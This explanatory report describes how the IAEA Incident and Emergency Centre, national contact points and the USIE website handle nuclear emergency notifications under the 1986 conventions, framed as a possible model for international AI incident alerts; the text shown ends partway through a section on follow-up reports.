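# The IAEA Incident and Emergency Centre, its national contact points and ConvEx exercises, and how they could be copied for AI alerts

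## What the Incident and Emergency Centre does and which treaties it serves

The Incident and Emergency Centre (IEC) is an office of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and publishes safety standards for it. Governments officially notify the centre of nuclear and radiological emergencies, which range from a reactor accident to the theft of a hospital's radiation source. The centre checks each message, passes it to other governments and coordinates international help if a state asks for it. It does this whatever the cause of the emergency. *Prepared to Respond*, an IAEA brochure on this work, lists accidents, natural disasters, negligence and security events as possible causes.

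The arrangement dates from the Chernobyl disaster. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and radiation monitors in Sweden detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had told anyone abroad. By September, governments had adopted two treaties, one on warning other states and one on helping them. The network that has since grown around the treaties is a possible model for AI alerts, meaning urgent official messages from one government to others about an AI incident that may affect them.

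### The two conventions

The Early Notification Convention is the treaty on warning (full text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*). Five of its articles matter most for the alert system.

Article 1 fixes which events count. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity under a state's jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped, or be likely to. And the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list of facilities and activities is broad:

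- nuclear reactors, wherever they are;
- fuel cycle plants and radioactive waste facilities;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste;
- radioisotopes in farming, industry, medicine and research; and
- radioisotope power sources on spacecraft.

The convention does not define "significance" or set a dose or quantity above which the duty to notify begins. The state where the accident occurred therefore makes the first judgement. If its government honestly concludes that the accident will stay within its borders, the treaty does not require it to tell anyone.

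If an accident meets the test in article 1, article 2 requires the state to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that the release may physically affect. The notice must give the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. The state may notify the other states directly or through the IAEA. It must then promptly supply any information it has that could help those states limit the harm. The treaty sets no deadline in hours for either duty; the working deadlines come from the IAEA's later manuals.

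Article 5 lists what the second step should contain, as far as the state has it:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility or activity involved;
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the general characteristics of the release, such as its probable form, quantity and height;
- current and forecast weather and water conditions;
- results of environmental monitoring;
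- protective measures taken or planned outside the site; and
- the predicted behaviour of the release over time.

The state must add to this information as the situation changes, until the emergency ends. Most of the list is there to help a neighbouring state work out where the plume is going and when it will arrive. The accident state may not yet know everything, so it can report an "assumed" cause.

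Under article 3, states "may" also report accidents that article 1 does not cover. This voluntary clause was a political compromise, because the list in article 1 leaves out nuclear weapons and weapon tests. Several governments objected when they joined, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* reproduces their declarations. India called the convention defective because it does not legally require nuclear-weapon states to report accidents with weapons. It ratified anyway, relying on assurances from the five nuclear-weapon states that they would report all accidents. Italy and Saudi Arabia went further, saying that states should report every accident, even one whose effects stay inside the country.

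Article 7 requires each party to tell the IAEA and the other parties who its competent authorities are, which can speak for the state, and to name a point of contact for sending and receiving notifications. These points of contact, and a focal point inside the IAEA, must be available at all times. The IAEA keeps a list of the authorities and points of contact.

The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lets a state ask other parties for help, directly or through the IAEA, whether or not the emergency began on its territory. A party that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.

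Nearly all states with nuclear power plants belong to the warning treaty. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) lists 136 parties in its *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, as of about autumn 2025. Four are organisations (Euratom, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization), which leaves 132 states. The NEA marks 31 of these as operating at least one nuclear power plant. The official status list, the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2023), showed 133 parties in November 2023, and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan have joined since. Registers differ slightly. For example, the NEA lists Liberia as a party, but the Dutch Treaty Database does not.

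North Korea, the notable absentee, signed in 1986 and declared that it would apply both conventions provisionally, but it has never ratified the warning treaty. The Assistance Convention has generally had slightly fewer parties than the warning treaty. In its 2025 safety report to its General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, the IAEA was still encouraging governments to join both.

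### Duty, expectation and encouragement

The treaty covers only the most serious cases, and much of what the centre handles falls outside it. States share information under three levels of commitment, and the level that applies determines what others can fairly complain about when a state stays silent.

A treaty duty is the strongest. It binds the parties in international law, and it applies only to the accidents in article 1.

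The IAEA's safety standards carry less legal weight than the treaties. GSR Part 7, published in 2015, sets requirements for emergency preparedness and response. IAEA standards bind only the agency itself and the operations it assists, even though GSR Part 7 uses the word "shall" throughout. Elsewhere, governments choose whether to adopt them. A state that ignores GSR Part 7 falls short of an agreed international standard but does not, for that reason alone, break a treaty.

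The weakest grade of reporting is voluntary. Through its General Conference and manuals, the IAEA encourages states to send advisory messages about lesser events, or about events likely to worry people abroad, but no rule obliges them to.

The convention covers a transboundary release, in which radioactive material crosses a border. The standard, GSR Part 7, uses the wider idea of a transnational emergency, which is one of actual, potential or perceived radiological significance for more than one state, even if no radioactive material crosses a border. Such an emergency may involve a dangerous source that thieves are suspected of having carried over a border, serious disruption to international trade or travel, or a fault in equipment that hospitals in other countries also use. It may even consist of great public concern in several countries over a hazard that is only perceived. A general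 emergency at a nuclear facility, the most serious of the four emergency classes, also counts if it could lead to a significant release across a border.

Three cases show the difference between the grades. If a damaged reactor is venting and the wind is blowing towards a neighbouring country, the treaty applies. If a radiotherapy source goes missing near a border, the treaty almost certainly does not apply, because nothing has been released, but GSR Part 7 does. The third case is real. On 1 January 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan's Ishikawa Prefecture, and according to the IAEA, it received a message just over an hour later that six Japanese nuclear power plants had potentially been affected. An earthquake near a plant triggers no duty under article 2 unless there is an actual or likely release, but other governments wanted to know, and the early message meant they did not have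 to guess.

The wider standard of "perceived" significance is less precise than the treaty's test of whether a plume crosses a border, so two competent governments can apply it to the same event and reach different answers. The treaty's narrower test is easier to argue about in law, but a state may not know whether it has been met until the release is well under way.

### From the first manual to a protected website

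A duty to notify "forthwith" is of little use until someone has decided which number to call and which form to fill in. The IAEA first set these details in 1989 in the Emergency Notification and Assistance Technical Operations Manual (ENATOM), which turned the two conventions into procedures.

Two websites followed in 2002. ENAC, named after the Early Notification and Assistance Conventions, carried official messages under those treaties. The Nuclear Events Web-based System (NEWS) carried reports of events that states had rated on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, a public severity scale that runs up to 7. Officials therefore had two places to report an accident, each with its own procedures.

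The IAEA set up the IEC in 2005, bringing its emergency work together in one office. According to the IAEA's fact sheet *Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2017), the need for an integrated centre had become more pressing because the agency expected nuclear applications to spread and concern was growing over malicious use of radioactive material. The second reason matters for how the centre works, because nobody may know at the first call whether a release is an accident or an attack. An office that handled only accidents would have to find out which it was before it could act.

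Member states also pressed for a single reporting channel. According to the IAEA's operations manual (2012), a General Conference resolution asked the Secretariat, the agency's staff, to streamline its reporting mechanisms, and another in 2007 welcomed the decision to build one global system out of the ENATOM and NEWS arrangements. The Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE) opened in 2011 as a protected website where official contact points, but not the public, can post and read emergency messages.

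The IAEA also replaced its manual, ENATOM, with the 65-page *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* (2012), known as IEComm. The next edition, the IAEA's *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* (2020), is dated 2019 but was published a year later, and runs to 120 pages. The IAEA's catalogue marks the 2012 edition as superseded but not the 2019 one, so the 2019 edition appears to be in force. The procedures described from here on come from that edition.

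Anyone can download the manual, but the IAEA shares the accompanying contact details only with member states and relevant international organisations, so that the lines stay free for emergencies.

### Roles, parts and modes

The convention gave the IAEA the modest job of receiving notifications, passing them on and supplying further information on request. The agency now has five roles in an emergency.

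1. It runs notification and official information exchange, through contact points that states have named. Stephani (2024), in *GSR Part 7 Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency*, a lecture by an officer of the centre, puts this role first.
2. It assesses the possible consequences of the emergency and how it is likely to develop. Member states added this task after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when many of them wanted more from Vienna than forwarded messages.
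3. It gives the public timely, clear and accurate information.
4. It arranges international assistance if a state requests it.
5. It coordinates the response of other international organisations, such as those for health, food and weather, under a joint plan.

The first role differs from the second and third because a relay passes on what the accident state has officially reported, while an assessment is the agency's own view. The accident state may not share that view, which depends heavily on data that only that state can provide.

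The centre shares these roles with staff from across the Secretariat through the Incident and Emergency System, of which it is the custodian. The system has four parts. A warning point can receive messages at any hour. On-call officers, trained in different specialities, assess each message and begin the response; the officer in charge is the Emergency Response Manager. An on-duty system supplies more trained staff, who can work in shifts during a long emergency. A steering group of senior managers gives direction in serious cases.

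Between emergencies, the centre's work is mostly upkeep. The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre* describes one group that maintains the rooms and equipment, trains responders and organises exercises and on-call duty, and another that supports the response. The centre also helps member states with their own preparedness and handles emergency communications and outreach. In 2024 the IAEA said the centre had 29 permanent experts, with over 200 staff on standby for a major emergency. The standby staff normally do other jobs in the agency.

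Staffing depends on the centre's mode. In normal mode, which is nearly all the time, staff do their ordinary jobs and the on-call officers remain reachable. In basic response mode, the on-call officers and any specialists they need respond to a particular event. In full response mode, staff work at the centre in shifts around the clock.

The IAEA describes the centre as "operational 24/7", but in normal mode nobody staffs the operations room continuously. A security control centre receives messages at all hours and alerts the on-call officers, who respond from wherever they are. The operations room is staffed around the clock only in what the IAEA calls "24/7 full-response mode".

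This is a sensible design for a rare event, and it satisfies article 7, which requires a continuously available focal point but does not mention a staffed room. However, it depends on the guard who picks up the telephone recognising the message and on the officer on call answering. Drills are held partly to test whether both happen.

### What the centre cannot do

The IEC relies on others to detect accidents. It has no sensors at the world's reactors and no independent way to notice that a radioactive source has gone missing. The IAEA runs the International Radiation Monitoring Information System for sharing radiation measurements, but states supply the readings. If a government doesn't report an event, the centre learns of it from a neighbouring country's monitors or the press, and can then ask that government about it.

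The Centre cannot make a government report an accident or answer its questions. Neither the Early Notification Convention nor the Assistance Convention gives the IAEA the power to inspect an accident site, or to fine or otherwise penalise a state for staying silent. The Centre also cannot send an assistance team to a country that has not asked for one.

A neighbour that received no warning can, in principle, take legal action. Under article 11 of the Early Notification Convention, the states should first consult each other. If that doesn't settle the dispute within a year, either side may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of this procedure when it joins the convention, and declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database show that many have, including China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. A complaint against a state that has opted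 out can go to arbitrators or judges only if that state agrees.

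## Appointing national contact points and keeping them reachable

The Incident and Emergency Centre must know whom to call to warn a government and who may send messages on that government's behalf. Article 7 of the Early Notification Convention therefore requires each party to name its contacts, and the IAEA's operations manual sets out the roles they fill. Each government has to choose institutions for these roles, tell the IAEA through the proper channel, and keep the details correct, possibly for years without an emergency.

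### The main roles

Each state names one national warning point, the institution that receives an alert first. Somebody there must be able to take a message at any hour and activate the national emergency system. In practice, staff need to know which officials to call and have their numbers, but they do not need to understand reactors. An English speaker must always be available, because alerts and calls from Vienna may be in English.

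A domestic competent authority speaks for the state about an emergency on the state's territory. It sends the official notification and answers the centre's questions. It must be able to verify facts, so it needs quick access to the plant, hospital or transport company involved, and staff who can assess what they are told. A state may name more than one authority, so the nuclear regulator might answer for reactors and the health ministry for radiation sources in hospitals.

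The competent authority for emergencies abroad receives the official information about accidents in other countries, asks for more if it needs to, and advises the ministries that have to decide about food imports, flights or travellers. A state names only one. Two authorities could send the centre conflicting questions and give ministers conflicting answers.

The roles are separate because they call for different people. A police officer on night duty can acknowledge an alert but should not be telling other governments whether a reactor core has melted, and the engineer who could tell them may be off duty. Splitting domestic from foreign emergencies also makes sense, because responding to a domestic one depends on access to the site, while responding to a foreign one depends on using other people's information. A state with no reactors still needs to prepare for both, because it probably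 has radiation sources of its own and may have neighbours with nuclear plants.

One institution can hold all the roles, but it then has to meet the requirements of each.

### Other contacts

The IAEA also keeps contacts for more specialised work:

- **Authorities under other conventions.** The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which covers theft and sabotage, has its own contact points. They can notify the IAEA through USIE, according to the IAEA's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication*, a leaflet on the protected website.
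- **INES national officers.** These officials share events that their country has rated on the international severity scale. They do so on USIE, and the IAEA makes information on those events available on its public NEWS site, as the IAEA's *Emergency notification and reporting* explains.
- **Radiation-data providers.** They supply readings to the International Radiation Monitoring Information System. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) puts the number of member states using it for regular sharing at 51 in 2024.
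- **Permanent missions.** A permanent mission is a state's diplomatic office at the IAEA. It carries formal correspondence and can help to find the right person in the capital, but it does not replace the warning point.

A readings specialist or an INES officer may work only office hours, so the state should not assume that it has a warning point just because several of its officials already deal with the IAEA.

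### From nomination to first test

A government that is starting from nothing would take the following steps.

1. It chooses the institutions and obtains their agreement. The warning point needs written instructions and an up-to-date list of people to call before it appears on any international list.
2. The foreign ministry or the permanent mission sends the designation to the IAEA. A regulator cannot simply appoint itself.
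3. The Incident and Emergency Centre checks that the designation came through the right channel.
4. The centre carries out a first communications test with the new contact point.
5. The contact details go into the address book, and the institution's staff use their accounts on USIE.

The security of the whole network depends on the check in step 3. If anyone could add contact details by writing to Vienna, an impostor could divert a state's warnings or send a false one from an address the centre believed to be genuine. Checking the sender of a later message is useful only if the original entry was genuine.

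The test in step 4 catches simpler mistakes before an emergency. For example, a phone number may lack its country code, or a switchboard may close at six.

The address book on USIE is a database of all official contact points. The convention lets a state that has an accident notify others without going through the IAEA, and a government can use the address book to reach a neighbour directly. One state's outdated entry is therefore a problem for every other state that may need to call it.

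### Who can do what on USIE

An official who may read alerts on the website should not necessarily be able to issue them, so restricting the site to officials is not enough. The IAEA limits access by role, requires two-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity) and encrypts the information that users exchange and store.

Within a contact point, an administrator manages the institution's users and details. An editor prepares messages and a publisher releases them. The liaison officer is the institution's link with the centre.

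Separating the editor's and publisher's jobs gives a second person the chance to catch an error, which matters when the message may lead another government to block food imports. But it can also cause delays. If the only publisher is on a plane, a finished notification stays in draft while the release continues. An authority that has to report at any hour therefore needs enough publishers to cover nights and holidays, and the warning point has to know which publishers are available.

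Two-factor login needs similar planning. If the second factor is a code on one officer's phone, the duty desk loses access when that officer goes home. Sharing a password would defeat the purpose of two-factor login, so each person on the rota needs their own working account and should have used it recently.

Staff can practise without using the live site. The IAEA provides a training website, an exercise website that mirrors the live one, and regular training sessions and webinars. States can run their own national or regional drills on the exercise site without waiting for the IAEA to organise one.

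Once a year, the centre asks the administrators whether the entries are still correct. This takes little effort and can find errors, but the questions may go to an administrator whose departure has made the entry wrong. An institution should therefore have at least two administrators, and each should formally hand over the role before leaving.

### Choosing the institutions

The hardest choice is usually where to put the warning point. A nuclear regulator has people who understand the message, but a police or civil-protection control room is already staffed around the clock.

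Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five full-time people. A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours each the desk needs 4.2 people before allowing for leave, illness and training. This is a heavy burden for a small regulator that may never receive a serious alert, whereas a police control room already has staff on duty overnight.

The regulator can instead put an officer on call at home, as the IAEA's own centre does in normal mode. The officer understands the subject and can start work at once, but the arrangement depends on one person being within reach of a charged telephone. It therefore needs a second officer who takes over automatically if the first does not answer.

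Staff at a police desk, by contrast, answer every call, but an alert about a foreign reactor will be one of the most unusual messages they ever receive, and they may be dealing with a road accident at the same time. Using a police desk also adds a step, because its staff still have to find an expert.

A state with no nuclear power plants and a small regulator would probably do better to appoint a police or civil-protection desk as its contact point, with short instructions to recognise the message, acknowledge it and ring the regulator's on-call officer. In a state with several reactors, the regulator is likely to keep emergency staff on call anyway, so routing the alert through the police gains little.

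Governments also have to decide whether to give all the roles to one institution. This avoids handover errors between institutions, and the person who reads the alert may be able to answer the questions that follow. However, a cyberattack or power cut there could leave the whole state unable to receive or answer alerts. Spreading the roles reduces that risk, but each institution may then assume that another has replied. Governments can prevent this with a written rule that names who replies to the IAEA and who steps in if they are unavailable.

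### Email, fax and telephone

The IAEA lists USIE, telephone, fax, email and video conference as ways for contact points to communicate with the centre. Each institution therefore has to choose its main channel for incoming alerts, usually between email and fax.

Fax has lasted because it prints the message in the duty room, where whoever is on shift can see it, and shows the sender whether the call connected. It also does not depend on anyone's mailbox. But a connected call does not prove that anyone has read the page, and many offices have removed their machines or no longer know who is responsible for refilling the paper.

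Email reaches several people at once, and they can forward it to a specialist without retyping it. But a spam filter can catch it, or it can sit unread while the recipient is on holiday. USIE sends users an alert when a new report appears, but they have to notice the alert and log in. An institution that loses its internet connection loses both email and USIE.

Email to a shared duty mailbox is the sensible main channel for most institutions today, if someone watches it at night. The backup should be a telephone line that does not run through the same network. Fax is worth keeping only where the duty room still uses it for other work, because otherwise the institution may rely on a machine that nobody checks.

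### Lithuania and Switzerland

Lithuania closed its last power reactor, at Ignalina, in 2009, but it still has a specialised nuclear regulator, the State Nuclear Power Safety Inspectorate (VATESI). VATESI (2025) describes how it worked with other authorities in June 2025, when the IAEA simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavoda plant. Lithuania was a receiving state in the scenario, so it had to understand a foreign accident and decide what to tell its own public.

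VATESI's specialists followed and analysed events, prepared information and practised coordinating messages to the public. The government's National Crisis Management Centre and the weather service also took part, as did the Radiation Protection Centre, which analysed environmental samples together with a laboratory at the old Ignalina plant.

This spreads the work among institutions that already have the skills, so the weather service doesn't have to learn nuclear engineering and VATESI doesn't have to maintain every laboratory. But the arrangement depends on the first message reaching all of them quickly. VATESI's account of the exercise does not identify the warning point, and a list of participants doesn't show who would take the first call at night. The crisis centre and the regulator are both plausible choices, for the reasons above.

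In Switzerland, which has operating reactors, the contact point for the IAEA is the National Emergency Operations Centre, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection. The centre also runs the national network of automatic radiation probes. A separate regulator, the Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate, supervises the nuclear plants.

The Swiss arrangement shows that a national contact point can be always reachable and also have radiation expertise, because a civil-protection centre can have its own specialists. The centre still depends on the regulator during an accident at a Swiss reactor, because the people who know most about the reactor work elsewhere. This dependence matters less when the accident is in another country.

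Lithuania's arrangement would suit a government whose agencies are used to working together, while the Swiss one needs a civil-protection service that can afford radiation experts. A poor country with one small regulator and a few radioactive sources in hospitals could copy neither in full, but it could give a police desk a clear instruction and pay one expert to be on call.

### How many states have signed up

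The best available figures give the number of people registered on USIE, not the number of states that have designated a warning point. A state can have an official account without having filled every role.

The undated IAEA leaflet gives the highest published count, more than 1,400 users from over 150 member states and 19 international organisations. It marks 20 years of uninterrupted operation, which must include USIE's predecessor, ENAC, so it probably dates from about 2022. An IAEA web page still online in 2024 gave over 1,000 users, and another gave more than 1,200. Those two figures are probably out of date, since all three sources give the same "over 150" for the number of states.

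If that reading is right, the website gained some 400 users with no visible change in the number of countries, so most of the new users would be officials in states that already had access. This is useful because a state with only one account could be left with none if that official resigned. The average is now about nine users per state, but a large nuclear country could have dozens of accounts and a small one only one.

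The IAEA has about 180 member states, so as many as 30 may have no registered contact point. The IAEA counted only 134 parties to the convention at the end of 2024, so at least 16 states have registered without being bound by it. Those governments evidently see some value in receiving the messages even though they have no treaty duty to send any.

More states have also registered contact points than have joined some other voluntary parts of the IAEA's emergency work. The IAEA reports that 130 member states had appointed coordinators by 2024 for a separate system in which governments assess their own preparedness. These coordinators fill in forms in advance, so their appointment is weak evidence of who would answer an emergency call.

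### Why contact points stop answering

Many listed contact points do not reply to test messages. In its 2024 communication tests, the IAEA received confirmation of a test message from only 42 per cent of emergency contact points, down from 51 per cent in 2023. These tests used USIE and other channels such as email and fax.

The result is poor, but the 58 per cent refers to contact points, and a country may have several, so it does not show how many countries were unreachable. A contact point where staff read the message but forgot to confirm it counts the same as one with a dead telephone line. In a real emergency, the centre would have to take time to find out which had happened.

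Outdated details are the simplest reason a contact point can't be reached. When a ministry moves to a new building or replaces its telephone system, staff may forget to tell the IAEA because nobody uses the listed number in their daily work. Even if the centre asks for updates every year, a wrong number can stay in its records for months, so the institution should put its IAEA entry on the same checklist as its building alarms and emergency generator.

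Staff turnover does more damage because it removes knowledge as well as a named contact. A new officer may have an account but not know what an advisory message is or who has authority to answer one. Face-to-face meetings help, and the IAEA has held them for competent authorities every two years since 2001. But according to the IAEA's *Third Meeting of the Competent Authorities*, the July 2005 meeting drew 101 representatives from 60 member states. Fewer than half of the IAEA's members at the time were therefore represented. Even a country that sends someone gains little if that person soon changes jobs and leaves no notes.

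A message can also arrive and not be passed on. Suppose a police control room receives an email in English about a reactor 800 kilometres away. The officer on duty has never seen such an alert, suspects a hoax and leaves it for the day shift. The government does not hear about it until morning, even though every communication line worked. It would cost almost nothing to keep a sheet beside the desk showing a genuine alert, the number of the on-call expert and instructions for checking the sender. The sheet has to cover test messages too, or staff will learn to ignore anything from Vienna.

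A state that has named no contact point is worse off than one whose entry is out of date. The centre can try its permanent mission or foreign ministry, but the diplomat who answers must then find someone at home with the authority to act. If the accident happens in that state, its officials may know what is happening but have no recognised way to report it, because the centre must first establish who they are.

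## Sending an alert, checking it and passing it on

Suppose the operator of a nuclear power plant 30 kilometres from a border declares a general emergency at 10:00. The government has to warn the neighbouring country and the Incident and Emergency Centre, and the centre has to warn everyone else. The IAEA's 2019 operations manual sets out the steps, from the form the duty officer fills in to the message announcing the end of the emergency.

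### Choosing the form

The officer chooses between four forms:

- a general emergency form, for the most serious class of emergency at a nuclear facility;
- a standard report form, for other events;
- a request for information; and
- a request for assistance.

A separate form for a general emergency is useful because the officer filling it in will have little time and few facts. A neighbouring government can start to act once it knows which plant is involved and whether a release has begun, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

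The choice depends on how the operator has classified the emergency. In a general emergency, people outside the site need urgent protection or may soon need it. A site area emergency mainly threatens people on the site and close to it, and a facility emergency threatens only those on the site. The lowest class, confusingly called an "alert", covers a smaller or uncertain loss of safety. An operator who hesitates over the class delays every later step, because the manual's suggested times run from the declaration.

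The standard report form has to cover a much wider range of events. The IAEA's superseded 2012 manual had separate procedures for the four emergency classes and for eight other types of event:

- other events in a nuclear installation;
- releases from a facility;
- missing dangerous sources;
- severe overexposure of people to radiation;
- space objects re-entering the atmosphere;
- elevated radiation levels of unknown origin;
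- criminal or other unauthorised acts; and
- other radiological events.

These events have little in common. There is no plant operator to ring about a falling satellite with radioactive material on board, though its path can be predicted. A missing source has an owner, but its location is unknown. If one form covers all these events, officers won't be able to fill in every field, so they need to know they can send it incomplete.

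They also need to know which reports belong in other systems. The 2012 manual warned readers not to confuse its arrangements with two other IAEA systems, the incident reporting system and the illicit trafficking database. A stolen source may need to be reported both in the trafficking database and on USIE. If somebody may be carrying the source across a border, the USIE warning needs to go out immediately, while the database entry can wait until after the weekend.

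When the 2012 edition of the manual came into force, the IAEA told governments to remove every copy of the previous edition from their operational systems and archive or destroy it. An officer working from an old copy could follow a procedure that the centre no longer uses.

If the accident state needs help, it uses the assistance form. According to the IAEA's *USIE* leaflet, these requests go through USIE to the Response and Assistance Network (RANET). Governments register with RANET the teams and equipment they could send abroad. The Assistance Convention requires the requesting state to specify the scope and type of help it needs, which it may not know in the first hour. The request is separate from the warning, so the warning does not have to wait for these details.

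### The treaty box

The form has a box that a state ticks to declare its message an official notification under the Early Notification Convention. By ticking it, the state accepts that the accident meets the test in article 1. Article 4 then requires the IAEA to "forthwith" inform the convention's parties, its own member states, any other state that may be physically affected and the relevant international organisations.

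If the state leaves the box unticked, other governments can still receive the warning, but the state has not accepted that the treaty required it to send one. It may be following the safety standard, GSR Part 7, or sending a voluntary advisory message. For example, Japan had no treaty duty to report the Ishikawa earthquake, but it reported no abnormalities at the six plants, according to an article carried by Energy Jobline.

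The box may also slow a government down, because ticking it admits that the accident could harm another country, and the foreign ministry may want its lawyers to review that first. At 10:20, with a reactor losing coolant, neither the lawyers nor the engineers know whether the release will cross the border. The sensible course is to send the report straight away and make the treaty declaration in a later message if the lawyers have not finished. The convention does not prevent this, since article 3 lets states report accidents that the convention does not cover.

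However, a government could use the box to avoid its duty by sending an advisory message about an accident that plainly meets article 1. Its neighbours would still have the warning, which matters most on the day of the accident, but they would have a weaker claim to detailed follow-up information, because the duty to supply it comes from the treaty.

### Which channels the accident state can use

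The primary channel is the USIE website. An editor at the competent authority fills in the online form, a publisher submits it, and the website alerts the centre that information has arrived.

If USIE is unavailable, the officer can fax the form or phone the centre. The manual bars email and video calls for the first notice but allows both for later communication.

An alert sent by email may sit unread, and a sender's address is easy to forge. A video call works only if someone at the other end is expecting it and both sides have working equipment, and it leaves no completed form for the centre to check or pass on.

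The rule applies only to a state's first notice to the centre. It does not stop the centre from using email to alert contact points, or a contact point from making a shared mailbox its main channel for incoming alerts. The two directions differ because the centre can send the same alert by several channels at once and see who has not confirmed it, whereas a state that has emailed the centre may believe it has done its duty.

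A telephone call works best as an addition to the form. It confirms that a person knows about the message, but figures and place names are easy to mishear, particularly when neither speaker is using their first language. The officer should therefore call to say that the form is coming or to check that it has arrived, and give the details in the form.

The same officer or a colleague also has to warn the neighbouring country. The address book on USIE lists that country's warning point, but a government with a plant near its border should also keep the number on paper at the duty desk and test it with the neighbour, so that nobody has to look it up for the first time during an accident.

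### Acknowledging, authenticating and verifying

When the message reaches Vienna, the centre's staff carry out three tasks, and the accident state should not mistake one for another.

The Centre's staff first acknowledge receipt of the alert, so that the accident state knows it can stop trying to get through. The acknowledgement does not mean that an expert has read the message or that other governments know about it.

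The centre then authenticates the message by confirming that it comes from a real contact point. This is easier on USIE, because the publisher has already passed the two-factor login. Anyone with a scanner can copy the letterhead and signature on a fax, so the safest check is to ring the number in the centre's own address book rather than the one printed on the fax, which a forger could have supplied.

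Verification concerns the content. The officer in Vienna confirms with the accident state that the centre has understood the message properly. Many of the possible misunderstandings are mundane:

- "10:00" may be local time or UTC;
- a dose rate may be in millisieverts or microsieverts per hour, which differ by a factor of a thousand;
- "release" may mean one that has begun or one that the operator expects; and
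- the distance to which people have been told to shelter may be a radius around the plant or the length of a sector downwind.

Any of these could lead another government to make the wrong decision. A five-minute phone call can resolve them all, as long as someone at the competent authority who understands the form is available. If the authority's only expert is busy advising the minister, verification is delayed.

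The centre can verify what a state means to report, but not whether the report is true, because it cannot inspect the plant. If the accident state reports that the containment is intact, the officer can confirm that this is what the state meant to say and ask how it knows. The IAEA's specialists may notice that the reported readings do not fit the reported damage, but that is part of their assessment, not of verification, and depends on having enough data.

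Security controls can show who sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way, but they cannot show whether the government that sent it is mistaken about its own reactor or playing down the damage. The IAEA claimed more than this when it announced USIE's launch. It described the information on the system as authenticated by the country reporting the event, and said the platform's security assured users that the information was reliable.

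### Publishing the message and alerting other states

Once the centre has checked the message, it publishes it on USIE and alerts the other contact points by email, fax or SMS. Officials then log in to read the full report. Keeping the report on the protected site lets the centre control who sees it and gives everyone the same version. If the accident state corrects a figure, officials who log in see the correction, whereas a faxed report would still show the old figure.

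Some reports appear on USIE without the centre having verified them, and a reader who assumes that it has checked every entry will give these too much weight. There is still good reason to allow unverified reports, because they can reach other governments sooner and because a state may not bother to share a minor event if it has to answer the centre's questions first.

The receiving officer therefore has to see which kind of report it is and act accordingly. An unchecked report of a reactor accident is enough reason to ring the national expert, look at the country's own radiation monitors and get a weather forecast. These steps do little harm if the report is wrong. Banning food imports or recalling aircraft is much harder to undo, so a distant state would normally wait for the centre to verify the report, or would ask the accident state directly. A neighbour downwind may not be able to wait,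 and telling people to stay indoors for two hours because of a mistaken report is a smaller error than leaving them outside under a plume.

### How long the route takes

The treaty sets no deadlines in hours, so the manual suggests some. The IAEA listed objectives for response times among the main changes in the 2012 edition, published the year after the Fukushima accident. The 2019 edition has a table of suggested times.

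Applied to the general emergency declared at 10:00, they give the following clock.

| Step | Suggested limit | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator declares a general emergency | – | 10:00 |
| Accident state tells its neighbours directly | 1 hour after the declaration | 11:00 |
| Accident state notifies the centre | 2 hours after the declaration | 12:00 |
| Centre acknowledges receipt | 15 minutes after receipt | 12:15 |
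| Centre verifies the content | 30 minutes after receipt | 12:30 |
| Centre informs all states | 2 hours after receipt | 14:00 |

None of these times is binding. A state that notifies the centre after two and a half hours has missed a target but has not broken the convention for that reason alone. If it waited a day, other states could fairly argue that it had not acted "forthwith", and could cite the manual's table in support. The times are also upper limits, and a well-prepared authority could finish the first two steps within a few minutes of each other.

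Even if everyone meets every target, some governments may not hear until 14:00, four hours after the declaration. That could be far too late for the neighbour, but it is probably soon enough for a country on another continent, whose first tasks are to answer questions from the public and advise its citizens abroad.

Suppose that the release starts at 10:00 and the wind blows straight towards the border at 18 kilometres an hour (5 metres a second). The front of the plume covers the 30 kilometres to the border in 100 minutes and crosses it at 11:40. A neighbour warned directly at 11:00 has 40 minutes to tell people to go indoors. If the accident state relies on the centre instead, the plume crosses the border 20 minutes before the deadline for the centre to receive the notification. By 14:00 the plume is 42 kilometres inside the neighbouring country.

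Real plumes spread out and change direction, and a release often starts some time after the declaration, which is one reason to declare early. But the calculation can also overestimate the time available. If the plant were 10 kilometres from the border, the plume would cross it at about 10:33, before the one-hour limit for direct warning. Two countries in that position need their own arrangement, faster than the manual's, such as an automatic call from the plant to both emergency services.

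The clock also leaves out the time the operator takes to recognise and classify the accident, and the time a contact point takes to pass the alert on within its own government.

The centre has up to two hours to inform states of a message that it has already verified in 30 minutes. This may be partly because the officer has to call in colleagues, prepare the alert and deal with the first questions. In a general emergency, the centre should aim to be much faster than the limit, and could publish a two-line warning first and the full report later.

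### Follow-up, public statements and the end of the emergency

The first message leaves most questions unanswered. The accident state then has to supply further information, and the manual gives two time limits for doing so, two hours and four hours. An authority that plans for two hours will meet both. It would be better if the IAEA chose one, because otherwise two governments could disagree about whether a report was late and both cite the manual.

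Two hours is not long for a team that is also managing a reactor accident. The best preparation is to give one person the sole job of updating USIE. That person should send each report when it is due, even if little has changed, because a neighbour in the south can still use a report such as "The release has not started, and the wind has moved to the north."

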